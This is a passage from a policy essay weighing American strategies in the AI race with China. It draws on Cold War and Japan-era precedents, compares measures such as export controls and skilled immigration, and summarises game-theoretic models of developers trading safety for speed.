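The same analysis describes the American strategy as a concentrated bet on high-end chips, huge data centres and ever larger models. China has spread smaller sums over manufacturing and consumer services, hoping for earlier gains and less risk of a bubble. Its bets can fail too. Subsidies have produced so many competitors that profits in its electric vehicle industry fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. But the United States has more to lose if investors lose faith in AI.

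If China stagnates, American investment in AI is worthwhile only if Americans use it. The evidence on American adoption is mixed, but better than claims of Chinese superiority suggest. In a 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, against 65% of American ones, though a slightly larger share of American organisations had fully implemented it. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4% in China.

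To include this bet in the invented payoffs, suppose that, if China stagnates, a programme concentrated on AI is worth 6 when AI raises productivity across the economy within a few years and −2 when the gains come late. At even odds the programme is worth 2, the figure used so far, while the best other use of the money is worth 3. The programme is worth more than that only if the chance of early gains is above 62.5%. The rapid progress of AI models in 2026 is a reason to think the chance is that high, but productivity responded slowly to computers, so it may be lower. Funding civilian research across many fields, which may well be the best other use, does not require a forecast about AI.

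## What happened when earlier rivals faltered

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) reports that after every major Chinese release since, people in Washington and Silicon Valley have asked who is winning. Since 1945 the United States has spent heavily to stay ahead of two technological rivals that later stagnated, the Soviet Union and Japan. Both cases show how much of that spending kept its value.

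### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. American intelligence had expected a launch, but the public had not. On 6 December, the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed on live television. Many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind, and that a rocket able to launch a satellite could also carry a nuclear warhead across the world.

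Politicians soon warned of a "missile gap". Some forecasters expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, fewer than the United States had. The Kennedy administration still began a build-up that included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw the build-up, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more accurately what Moscow planned.

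The United States would have had no reason to build those missiles without a rival, and fear led it to build too many. The missiles were also valuable mostly for the advantage they gave over the Soviet Union, so their value shrank when it collapsed in 1991.

The civilian response to Sputnik kept its value much better. The National Defense Education Act of 1958 authorised roughly $1 billion for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. Congress more than tripled the National Science Foundation's budget in one year, from $40 million to $134 million. The government also created two agencies in 1958, NASA for civilian space flight and the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, for military research. DARPA later paid for the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew.

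Education and basic science would have been worth paying for without the Soviet Union, and some of the reforms were already under way. According to the magazine Astronomy, high school science before the mid-1950s dealt mostly with everyday matters such as nutrition, while scientists wanted pupils to learn about experiments and data. The National Science Foundation was funding a new physics course by 1956, a year before Sputnik. Fear of the Soviet Union helped because it brought money to people who already had plans for it.

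### What Apollo did for the economy

The Apollo programme to land people on the Moon cost far more. In 2021 prices, NASA's budget rose from about $7 billion in 1961, when Kennedy set the goal, to about $51 billion in 1966, or 4.4% of federal spending. Private contractors did most of the work, and their staff on NASA projects grew from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. Universities supplied less than 2% of the workforce.

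It is hard to measure what this did for the economy, because NASA hired companies that were already good at the relevant technology and might have grown anyway. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) therefore uses declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify what a space programme needed, independently of NASA's choices. It then searches American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies, to find which industries in which counties already had the right skills. It compares these local industries with others before and after the race began, using manufacturing data for large urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

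Contractors' employment, capital and output grew by 35% to 50%, as Kantor explained in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). But the gains did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties, and the contractors did not become much more productive. New technologies often take decades to pay off, yet the effects were not much bigger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s.

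Kantor and Whalley estimate that each dollar of NASA contracts added about 30 cents to local output, a fiscal multiplier of about 0.3. Kantor's employer, Florida State University (2026), compares this with a multiplier of 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general.

The exact multiplier is uncertain. An earlier working paper by Kantor and Whalley (2023), *Moonshot*, put it at 1.6, close to an estimate of 1.8 for other government spending. In both versions, the space race did no more for output than ordinary spending. Both cover only manufacturing and, according to the working paper, miss any benefits from NASA's own centres and from its spending at universities. Weather forecasting and satellite communications, for example, are services, so most of their value would not appear in the estimates.

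Whalley suggests judging a programme like Apollo by how much people value completing the mission. For Kennedy, most of that value lay in beating the Soviet Union. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, he told NASA's administrator that he was "not that interested in space" and that only the race justified spending so much. Without the race, Apollo would probably not have been worth its cost, at least on that schedule. Fear of losing helped NASA reach its goal, but it also favoured a visible goal over research with wider uses. Kantor describes Apollo as an engineering feat that sped up existing ideas and did not necessarily produce new knowledge.

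NASA's share of federal spending also fell, to 1.9% by 1970, the year after the first Moon landing, and was mostly below 1% from 1975. The Soviet economy began to stagnate only in the 1970s, so Congress lost interest because America had won the race, before the Soviet decline was clear.

### Japan and the Fifth Generation

By the early 1980s, Congress was more worried about Japan as an economic competitor. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would use many processors at once and reason by formal logic. The ministry hoped they would put Japan ahead in AI.

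The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) set out a plan to create "machine intelligence" and estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. DARPA wanted to demonstrate the technology in a self-driving vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles. By 1993 it had spent $1 billion on the initiative.

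*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, concludes that DARPA's written plan relied mainly on military needs, but that the threat from Japan did most to persuade Congress. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum told a House committee that Japan was about to overtake the United States in AI. A leading congressional staff member urged DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, to spend substantially more than the $50 million he had requested for the first year. Cooper had returned from a visit to Japan sure that its researchers were far behind and on the wrong track, but he used the threat anyway, later admitting, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies."

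Cooper was right about the Japanese project, which cost more than ¥50 billion (about $400 million) and failed commercially. The United States therefore spent about two and a half times as much on its response.

DARPA's Strategic Computing initiative did not produce machine intelligence. DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant, partly because computer vision and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) did not work well enough. But speech recognition met or exceeded its targets, and the navy received two useful planning programs. Supporters say DART, a program for planning military transport, contributed enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all of the initiative's AI spending.

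In *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, John Alic thinks calling the initiative a failure would be misleading, because its goals kept changing and such research takes a long time to produce results. But in 2003 he could find few civilian products. Thinking Machines, the company that best represented the initiative, had supplied about 90% of its machines to federal agencies or defence contractors before it went bankrupt. AI now relies on many processors working in parallel, which partly vindicates DARPA's interest in them, although today's AI chips descend mainly from graphics chips for video games.

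Some of this research would have been worth funding even without competition from Japan. For example, DARPA had begun MOSIS, a service that let university researchers get their chip designs manufactured, before the initiative. The full billion dollars is much harder to justify. Fear of Japan helped win the money but seems to have distorted how DARPA spent it. Cooper had to promise impressive applications, and two respected computer engineers on a Pentagon advisory panel, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, warned that AI was not ready for them. Brooks wanted to support powerful small computers instead, which later became important to the industry.

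The initiative also left out computer networks for most of its life, and the National Science Foundation led government support for them. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, wonders what would have happened if DARPA had spent the money on networks instead of AI. Japan was only partly to blame for these choices, since DARPA's own computer scientists had wanted to pursue AI from the start.

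### The chip agreement and SEMATECH

The United States had better reason to worry about computer chips. Japanese companies were rapidly taking market share from American ones, and in 1987 the Defense Science Board called this a national security issue, according to the National Academies.

In a 1986 agreement with the United States, Japan promised to stop its companies from selling chips below cost and to help foreign companies sell more in Japan. In 1987 the United States decided that Japan was not complying and imposed 100% tariffs on some Japanese goods. Foreign companies reached the target of 20% of the Japanese chip market by the end of 1992. But the agreement also raised the price of memory chips, which hurt American computer makers and increased Japanese chip makers' profits. American customers paid for much of the agreement, which would have made no sense without a foreign rival.

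The other remedy was SEMATECH, a research consortium that fourteen American chip makers formed in 1987 to improve manufacturing. The Defense Department paid roughly half of the consortium's annual budget of about $200 million. Federal spending on it eventually reached about $850 million, according to the National Academies.

Whether that subsidy was justified depends partly on how the companies used it. Public money could help if a consortium committed its members to doing more of the research that competitors can copy. But if the members were all paying for the same tests, they would have a reason to share the results without a subsidy. If fourteen companies would each have spent $1 million testing the same machine, one shared test saves $13 million.

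Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared SEMATECH members with other American chip companies from 1970 to 1993, allowing for lasting differences between companies and industry-wide changes. They estimated that SEMATECH led its members to cut their own research spending by about 1.4% of sales, or roughly $300 million a year. This is consistent with members sharing research, in which case the cut would be a saving. The study could not determine whether SEMATECH made its members more productive.

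In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang found serious errors in those results. Two sets of estimates were swapped in a table, one figure was about a hundred times too large, and some companies in the sample did not make chips. After adding more companies and data up to 1998, they still found signs that members had cut their research spending, but the margins of error were large. They also argued that a cut would not prove the subsidy unnecessary, because companies that share the cost of early work can then afford later projects that no company would otherwise have started.

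The best evidence that SEMATECH was useful is that its members kept paying for it after federal funding ended in 1996, and paid more than before. Japan had been stagnating for several years by then, so the consortium was evidently worth its cost to them without a strong rival. This does not show that taxpayers got good value for their $850 million, or that the companies needed the money to start the consortium. Fear of Japan probably helped by making competitors willing to work together on a specific problem. It also led them to exclude foreign-owned companies, a rule that SEMATECH's successor dropped in the late 1990s.

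American chip makers recovered in the early 1990s, but SEMATECH was only one possible cause. Irwin and Klenow also point to a weaker dollar, the agreement with Japan, and a shift in importance from memory chips to microprocessors, which American companies made well.

In *The U.S. Tech Industry Needs China*, the economist Keyu Jin (2023) gives competition with Japan more credit. She argues that it prompted laws in 1980 that encouraged universities and national laboratories to pass their discoveries to industry, and that American companies learned from Japanese manufacturing. These changes cost little and would have been worth making anyway. Her claim that they caused the productivity boom of the 1990s is less convincing, partly because one of her examples is the World Wide Web, which was invented in Europe.

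Japan's stock and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s, and its growth fell from about 4% a year in the 1980s to about 1% over the next two decades. Japanese companies' share of world chip sales fell from about half in 1988 to about a tenth in 2019. The crash came mainly from domestic lending and property speculation, so American technology policy probably did little to cause it. Much of the lost chip business went to South Korea and Taiwan, which the American measures had not targeted.

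### Limits of the comparison

The Soviet Union and Japan are only two cases, and because both later stagnated, they can't show how often rivals stagnate. Both were also weaker than China in important ways. The Soviet economy was never close to the size of America's. Japan has less than half the American population, and it was an ally that relied on American protection, so we can learn little from its decline about whether a fading power becomes more dangerous.

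Nobody can observe what the United States would have done without these rivals. Congress might have increased research spending more slowly, or spent the money better. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003, when the country had no close rival, so fear of a rival is not the only reason it funds research.

The government also began these programmes while the rival was still advancing, and most of the spending on Apollo and Strategic Computing came before the rival's weakness was obvious. The programmes therefore show what past spending is worth after a rival weakens, but they are poor evidence on whether to start a programme when a rival may already be stagnating.

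Advanced AI could also cause much worse accidents than most of these technologies. A fire during a test killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, and Strategic Computing wasted some public money, but neither programme put the whole country at risk. The missile build-up did, because each side added weapons that someone could launch by mistake. The American build-up began in response to a missile gap that did not exist.

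## Which leadership measures pay off either way

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American schools and universities still benefited from the spending that followed Sputnik, while the extra missiles lost most of their value. Today's leadership measures also differ in how much value they would keep if China stagnated. A measure can create value at home, deny value to China, or shift a burden from one group to another, and many do more than one of these.

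A research grant creates value at home, which is an absolute gain, whereas a ban on chip sales brings a relative gain by denying value to China. A tax break for a data centre that a company would have built anyway only moves part of the cost to taxpayers.

Suppose, for illustration, that a research programme costs 2 and produces 5 at home, a net gain of 3 whether or not China stagnates. A chip ban costs 1 in lost sales and sets China back by 6. If China is a strong rival and each point it loses is worth a full point to the United States, the ban yields a net gain of 5. If China's AI has stalled and each point it loses is worth only a tenth as much, the ban yields a net loss of 0.4 (0.6 − 1).

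However, the ban would still be worth keeping if it caused China's AI to stall, because lifting it could end the stall.

### The measures compared

In this table, "pays" means that the measure probably brings the United States more than it costs, though another use of the money could be better.

| Measure | What it mainly does | If China's AI advances | If China's AI stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic research** | Creates value at home | Pays | Pays |
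| **Skilled immigration** | Creates value at home and takes talent from China | Pays most | Pays |
| **Energy and grid** | Creates value at home | Pays | Pays if others can use the power |
| **Government capacity to test models** | Creates value at home | Pays | Pays |
| **Chip subsidies** | Move costs to taxpayers and insure against a war over Taiwan | Probably pay | Pay if Taiwan is still at risk |
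| **Export controls** | Deny value to China | May pay, depending on how long the contest lasts | Lose, unless they caused the stall |
| **Promotion of American AI abroad** | Wins customers, partly at taxpayers' expense | Probably pays | Mostly unnecessary |
| **Lighter regulation** | Creates value or moves costs to the public | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |

Basic research has the best evidence of paying off whether or not China stagnates, because economists have measured its returns without reference to any rival. Expanding the energy supply should also pay off either way. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the advisory firm American Global Strategies, attributes the shortage of power and data centres to slow permits. Faster permits cost the government little, and if AI disappoints, homes and factories can use the electricity. However, a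 utility could build a line for one data centre and charge all its customers for it, leaving households to pay if the data centre closes.

Testing models is useful whether or not China stagnates, because criminals can misuse American models as well as Chinese ones. It can also help the government use AI sooner. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, writes that approving a model for sensitive military work can take more than a year. He cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a 20-month-old model, partly because certification of newer ones lagged. More testers might shorten that delay.

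Chip subsidies are harder to judge. Mazarr (2026), in *A Networked Leapfrog Strategy to Recapture Technology Leadership*, credits $39 billion of subsidies under the CHIPS Act with generating more than $450 billion of private investment. Companies would have made some of that investment anyway, but if the subsidies caused even about 9% of it, they generated as much investment as they cost. The factories also reduce American dependence on Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips. If Hal Brands is right that a fading China is more likely to attack, reducing that dependence could be worth as much when China stagnates as when it advances.

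The CHIPS Act also funded research, the part of the law most likely to be useful whether or not China stagnates. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that most of that research money is now on hold.

Promoting American AI abroad makes most sense when foreign customers have a good Chinese alternative. If Chinese AI stalled, most of them would buy American products without Washington's help. Promotion also conflicts with export controls. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American companies are trying to win customers. The rule exempts many sales to American-owned users, so it favours American cloud companies over local buyers.

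Lighter regulation can mean removing very different kinds of rules. American Global Strategies argues that China's industries are very lightly regulated, while Graylin calls its AI industry one of the most heavily regulated in the world. Both can be right, because Chinese companies may find it easy to build a factory even though the government reviews their models before release. Removing a rule that delays a power line for no good reason is beneficial whether or not China stagnates. But if a government removes a rule that makes companies pay for the harm their products do, the people harmed bear the cost instead, and accidents may become more likely.

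### Skilled immigration

American AI depends heavily on researchers from China. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied where researchers with papers accepted by the 2022 NeurIPS conference came from. Of those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a proxy for birthplace, but a good one for most Chinese researchers.

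Admitting Chinese AI researchers is unusual among leadership measures because the United States gains talent that China loses. The researchers are just as useful if Chinese AI stalls. Stagnation might even make recruitment easier, because a weak job market in China would give them a reason to leave.

If one in ten of the Chinese researchers at American institutions in MacroPolo's sample left, those institutions would lose about 4% of their leading AI researchers. China would gain most of them if they went home.

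Washington has made it harder for foreign researchers to come and stay. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that investigated many academics before the department ended it in 2022. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for most new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, for workers applying from abroad. An AI company that pays a researcher a million dollars a year can afford that fee, but the start-ups and universities where many researchers begin their American careers often cannot.

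The effect of the earlier campaign is clearest in scientists' own accounts. In *Caught in the crossfire*, Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities and found that 61% had thought about leaving the United States. They also found a steady rise in the number of such scientists moving back to China.

Few of the strongest AI researchers have left, though. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, and found in 2025 that 87 were still there. The greater danger is probably that fewer newcomers will come. Counts of departures don't include students who choose Shanghai or Singapore over Stanford, so the loss could take years to show.

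Open immigration also carries a risk that some researchers will pass secrets to Beijing, willingly or under pressure. Screening people who will work with sensitive technology addresses this more directly than a fee, which falls equally on spies and honest engineers. Screening also does much less harm than losing a large share of the country's best researchers.

### How the export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the export controls. An exporter needs a licence from BIS to sell a covered chip to China. The controls began in October 2022 with advanced chips and the machines that make them. They also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, including those TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan.

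Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse a licence for any advanced AI chip bound for China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended that presumption for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower power. BIS now reviews applications for these chips case by case. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders, and that shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of those to American users. An independent American laboratory must also test each shipment.

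The US government required Nvidia's H200 chips to pass through the United States so that it could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing then held up the chips. When the first deliveries arrived in August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside mainland China.

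In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in one quarter. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. China's government wants its companies to depend less on American technology, even though they are short of computing power.

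That same month BIS also restricted Chinese companies' renting of American chips in data centres abroad, which the old rules barely touched. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for chips bound for any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance across those customers, equivalent to about 760 H200s at about 15,800 units each. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

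The rule took effect on 19 November and has already changed behaviour. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related data centres. But Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

### What the controls have done to Chinese computing power

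The controls have greatly reduced the number of good chips China can make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. In computing power, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, and Nvidia's to 23 million.

Memory is now the main bottleneck in China's AI chip production. AI chips need fast memory beside the processor, and China makes little of it. About a third of Huawei's chips this year will use foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times China's domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

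American policy on finished chips affects China's computing power as much as Chinese manufacturing does. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much processing power as everything Huawei will make this year. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China an amount of computing power that it could not produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

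Smuggling weakens the controls too. Nanos and colleagues, whose firm SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip industry, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip and its share of other equipment draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is 750,000 to a million chips, probably with more computing power than all the chips Huawei makes in a year.

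Part of the evidence for smuggling comes from trade statistics. China's customs records show imports of Taiwanese servers worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The gap alone therefore does not prove smuggling, but the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers.

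The controls have therefore made Chinese computing power scarcer without cutting it off. It is harder to say how much they have slowed Chinese model development. Graylin argues that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening the rules. The best estimates put the gap somewhat wider than that, but it has clearly narrowed since 2022. The controls did not prevent this, but Chinese laboratories might have narrowed the gap faster with all the chips they wanted.

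### Do the controls make China more self-reliant?

CSIS argues that the controls have mainly sped up China's drive to make its own chips. Beijing had spent about $150 billion on the industry since 2014, but Chinese buyers preferred foreign chips because they were better. Domestic chips met only about 30% of demand in 2025, against an official target of 70%. Once buyers feared that Washington would cut them off, they had a reason of their own to buy Chinese chips.

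The change is clearest in chipmaking machines, where Chinese suppliers' share of their home market grew from 10–15% before the controls to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. CSIS also cites a forecast that Chinese companies will supply half of the country's AI chips in 2026, and reports that scientists in Shenzhen have built a version of the advanced lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

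Domestic market share exaggerates China's progress in making chips. If Chinese companies buy 90 foreign chips and 10 domestic ones, and a ban cuts the foreign chips to 10, the domestic share rises from 10% to 50% even though China makes no more chips than before. China's output of chips and chipmaking machines is growing, but Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

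It is also unclear how much of the growth the controls caused. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) finds only that the controls coincided with faster Chinese production. It adds that scarcity probably encouraged Chinese laboratories to find efficient methods, which they then published. Hugging Face hosts these laboratories' models, so it benefits when the models are popular. Beijing also began its plans eight years before the controls, and has kept H200s out even when Washington was willing to sell them.

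### Slowing China or running faster

People who think only the relative lead matters have a simple case for the controls, since delaying China by a month is worth as much as moving a month faster. Delaying China may also be much cheaper. Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion a quarter come to about $10 billion a year, less than 2% of what Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together planned to spend in 2026. The full cost is higher, because Beijing was limiting those sales and the controls also cover better chips.

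Protection from cyberattacks is the clearest example of a benefit that depends on relative position. Noahpinion describes a scenario in which China has a big enough lead in AI to break into American banks and erase people's savings. The United States could not do the same in return, because China's better models would protect its networks. Protection in this scenario depends on the difference between the two countries' models, so slowing China would preserve it just as well as speeding up American AI development would.

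American Global Strategies, by contrast, argues that success depends on whether the United States keeps producing breakthroughs and getting others to adopt them, and that trying to slow China is likely to backfire. It expects controls to hurt American companies more and China less as Chinese substitutes improve, and would keep them only for a few key technologies that threaten national security. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has likewise called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country."

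Graylin would limit the controls to military uses and weapons of mass destruction, and replace the arms race with something like the space race. He credits the space race with GPS, Teflon and the forerunner of the internet. But a DuPont chemist discovered Teflon in 1938, the internet's forerunner, the ARPANET, was not part of the space programme, and the gains from Apollo did not spread to other industries.

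Most of these people have a stake in the answer. Huang's company sells the chips, and he lobbied for months to export the H200. American Global Strategies advises clients, and its programme of low taxes, light regulation and easier exports would suit large technology companies. Graylin has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. On the other side, Anthropic wants tighter controls on its Chinese competitors. These interests don't show who is right, but they are a reason to give the measurements more weight than the predictions.

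The dispute depends largely on how long the race will last. In another invented example, the controls slow China's progress by 20% for five years, which adds 12 months to the American lead. They also push China to build its own chip industry, and from then on it moves 10% faster than it would have otherwise. China then regains 1.2 months a year, so it needs ten years to undo the effect. If it moves 40% faster instead, it needs two and a half years.

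If AI becomes decisive before 2030, as Anthropic expects, China's new chip industry will arrive too late to matter much, and export controls look worthwhile. If the contest lasts for decades, the controls could leave the United States with a stronger rival and less leverage over it. Measures on research, immigration and energy do not carry this risk, so the case for them is much easier to make.

### Mazarr's leapfrog strategy

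Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, wants the United States to skip the current generation of a technology and develop the one that replaces it. This would let the country compete without denying China technology or matching its manufacturing capacity. He thinks China's manufacturing and state funding are too strong to challenge directly. In 2024, for example, China's largest commercial shipbuilder produced more tonnage than the American industry had built since the Second World War.

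The government would fund work on fusion, advanced geothermal power and new ways to store energy instead of trying to win back solar panels. It would look for the successor to 5G networks rather than compete with Huawei in building them. His other examples are non-silicon computer chips, medical diagnostics and advanced manufacturing. The government would pay for many risky experiments and expect most to fail. If a few succeeded, China's investment in the old technology would lose much of its value.

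Mazarr wants public money to fund research and projects that private investors avoid because the benefits are widely shared, the work takes too long, or the risk is too high. By that test, AI itself needs little help, because companies already invest hundreds of billions of dollars in it. He sees AI mainly as a tool for the other research. He cites Apollo and DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative as precedents, though both have a more mixed record than he suggests.

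He accepts that China could copy a new technology within a few years or respond with its own bold bets, but he thinks breaking China's hold on a market would still be worth it. He also recommends choosing technologies that are hard to copy, such as those that rely on complicated manufacturing.

His strategy has five objectives, none of which requires the United States to dominate any field. Keeping American science world-class and spreading new technology through the economy would make sense even without a rival. Two other objectives depend on there being one: preventing a rival from gaining a lasting advantage in a critical field, and keeping American and allied standards influential abroad. The United States would achieve both of these with little effort if Chinese technology stalled.

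The remaining objective is to avoid dangerous dependence on foreign supplies. Whether this still matters if China stagnates depends on the kind of stagnation. Even with a weak economy, China could control most of the world's batteries and processed minerals, and a government in trouble might be more willing to cut off customers.

China's strength matters more for the choice of methods than for the choice of objectives. Mazarr asks whether $100 billion would do more good if it went to ordinary research, better science education and scholarships for foreign researchers instead of leapfrog projects. He replies that steady improvements cannot beat China's structural advantages, and that the value of education is hard to measure. The first reply holds only while China is strong, because steady improvements would be enough to stay ahead of a stalled rival. The government could then choose projects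 purely for their returns. Economists have measured high returns for civilian research across many fields, but there is no comparable estimate for leapfrog projects. Some of these would still be worth funding, because cheap fusion power would be valuable whatever happens in China.

Mazarr would also share the work with Japan, South Korea, European countries and others, which could double or triple a fund of $50 billion to $100 billion. Foreigners already benefit from American civilian research without paying for it, and a joint fund would make some of them contribute. The United States would give up the chance to keep the discoveries for itself, a serious loss if it wants to be ahead of everyone but a small one if it mainly wants the technology.

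## How racing changes the risks from AI itself

The gains and losses counted so far depend on which country has the better AI. A race can also change how dangerous AI itself is. A lab that expects a rival to overtake it may test its models less, and a mistake with a powerful enough system could harm every country, whoever built it.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

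A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the cut makes disaster more likely by ε in that case, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(e × n). If that value is more than 1, they choose complete safety.

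With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two rivals reduces their risk to zero. A higher µ also makes the race safer, because a team then gains less by skimping on precautions. Nobody knows µ for AI, so these percentages are not forecasts, but they show how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still run a high risk of one.

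More surprisingly, the race usually becomes more dangerous when the teams know more. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0% | 60% |
| **Only its own capability** | 33% | 67% |
| **Every team's capability** | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When every team's capability is public, the runner-up can win only by being less careful than the leader, and the further behind it is, the more safety it has to give up. A larger lead therefore lets the leader be more careful. In the model, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between the teams. Between bitter rivals (e = 1), a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 allows complete safety.

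This supports part of the case for American leadership, since a long lead allows the leader to be careful. But it also makes a narrow lead over a hostile rival one of the most dangerous positions, and the American lead in released models is narrow.

People in an experiment behaved somewhat like the teams in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more, but it increased that player's risk of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had, and tended to choose it less when they were ahead.

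The evidence for the effect of being ahead is weak. The researchers looked for it only after their planned tests had found nothing, and it was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Real competitors might also be more reckless than the players, because an AI disaster could hurt everyone, whereas setbacks in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risks.

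### When rivals can respond

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its safety level once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, and becomes more likely as the gap grows. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

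In a comparison of two simple patterns, racing and pacing, only racing is stable if the danger is low. If the danger is high, only pacing is stable, with the leader stopping at some distance beyond existing safety knowledge and waiting. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last, so firms with the same technology and profits could race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other. Faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain.

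In this model, more information about rivals makes restraint easier. A firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, so the rival gains little by cheating. If firms can hide new AI models for some months, restraint is harder, because a cheat can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. This model seems closer to the present contest, because companies release AI models every few months and respond to one another. But they also keep their strongest AI models internal for a time, which makes restraint harder. The model covers profit-seeking firms, though the two economists think it might also apply to the United States and China.

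### A race that defeats itself

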